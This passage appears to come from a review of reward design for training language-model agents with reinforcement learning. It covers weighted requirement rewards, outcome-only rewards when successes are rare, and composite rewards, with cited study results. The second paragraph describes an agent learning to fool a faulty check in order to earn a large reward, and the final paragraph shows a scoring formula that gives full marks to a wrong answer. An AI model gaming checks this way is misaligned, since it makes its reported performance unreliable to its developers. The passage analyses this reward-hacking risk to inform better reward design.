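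On held-out tasks, training with these weights started behind equal weights (0.63 against 0.68) but ended ahead (0.76 against 0.67). The effect on task completion is less clear. The agent completed 32.7% of AutomationBench tasks after supervised fine-tuning alone and 32.3% after reinforcement learning with the new reward. Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, and *CompoWorld* attributes most of the overall improvement to fine-tuning.

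The method can't distinguish between attempts on a requirement that they all fail. It also gives more weight to any requirement that is rarely met, whether because the requirement is difficult or because its check is faulty, so an agent that learns to fool the check for such a requirement earns a large reward. With old data, the pass rates are those of the behaviour policy, so a requirement that the behaviour policy rarely met would keep its high weight until the developer collected new attempts, even if the current policy already meets it reliably.

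### When the outcome alone gives no signal

Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that every added component gives the policy something else to exploit, which is a reason to reward only the outcome. But an outcome-only reward gives the agent little to learn from when success is rare. If an agent solves a task once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. In those groups, group-centred weights are all zero, linear weights leave the agent nothing to imitate, and exponential weights make it imitate every attempt equally.

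In grid-world experiments by Wang and colleagues, intermediate rewards helped on one task and hurt on another. On a task with a key and a door, which has clear stages to reward, hand-written rewards for reaching subgoals raised the success rate from 2.3% to 100%. On a task with only one goal, located somewhere in four connected rooms, hand-written rewards lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%.

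Denser feedback doesn't always get training started. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it initially never solved. Outcome rewards and three methods intended for difficult tasks all failed. Two of those methods score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, so every step scores zero when no continuation succeeds. Using a stronger helper model produced nonzero scores for about half the steps, but the trained model's responses often degenerated into repetition.

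Adding smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without changing the outcome reward. The choice of easier tasks mattered, because graphs with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and stop. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test hand-built components, so their study doesn't show that a composite reward would have failed. Adding easier tasks is an alternative that creates no new component to exploit.

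Composite rewards may add little once successes are reasonably common. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two models to translate sentences into commands or database queries, after supervised fine-tuning. They compared a reward for exact matches with a composite that scored the words used and the pattern of the output. On commands longer than those in training, the composite raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18.5% to 23.4% but lowered a Qwen model's from 22.7% to 21.8%. Most other differences were within two percentage points in either direction.

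The composite reward can also give the maximum score to a wrong output. For the instruction "jump twice and turn left", the output "turn left twice and jump" uses the right words in the right pattern, so it gets full marks under the published formula. The models still improved on exact matches, probably because fine-tuning had made such swaps rare before the composite could reward them.
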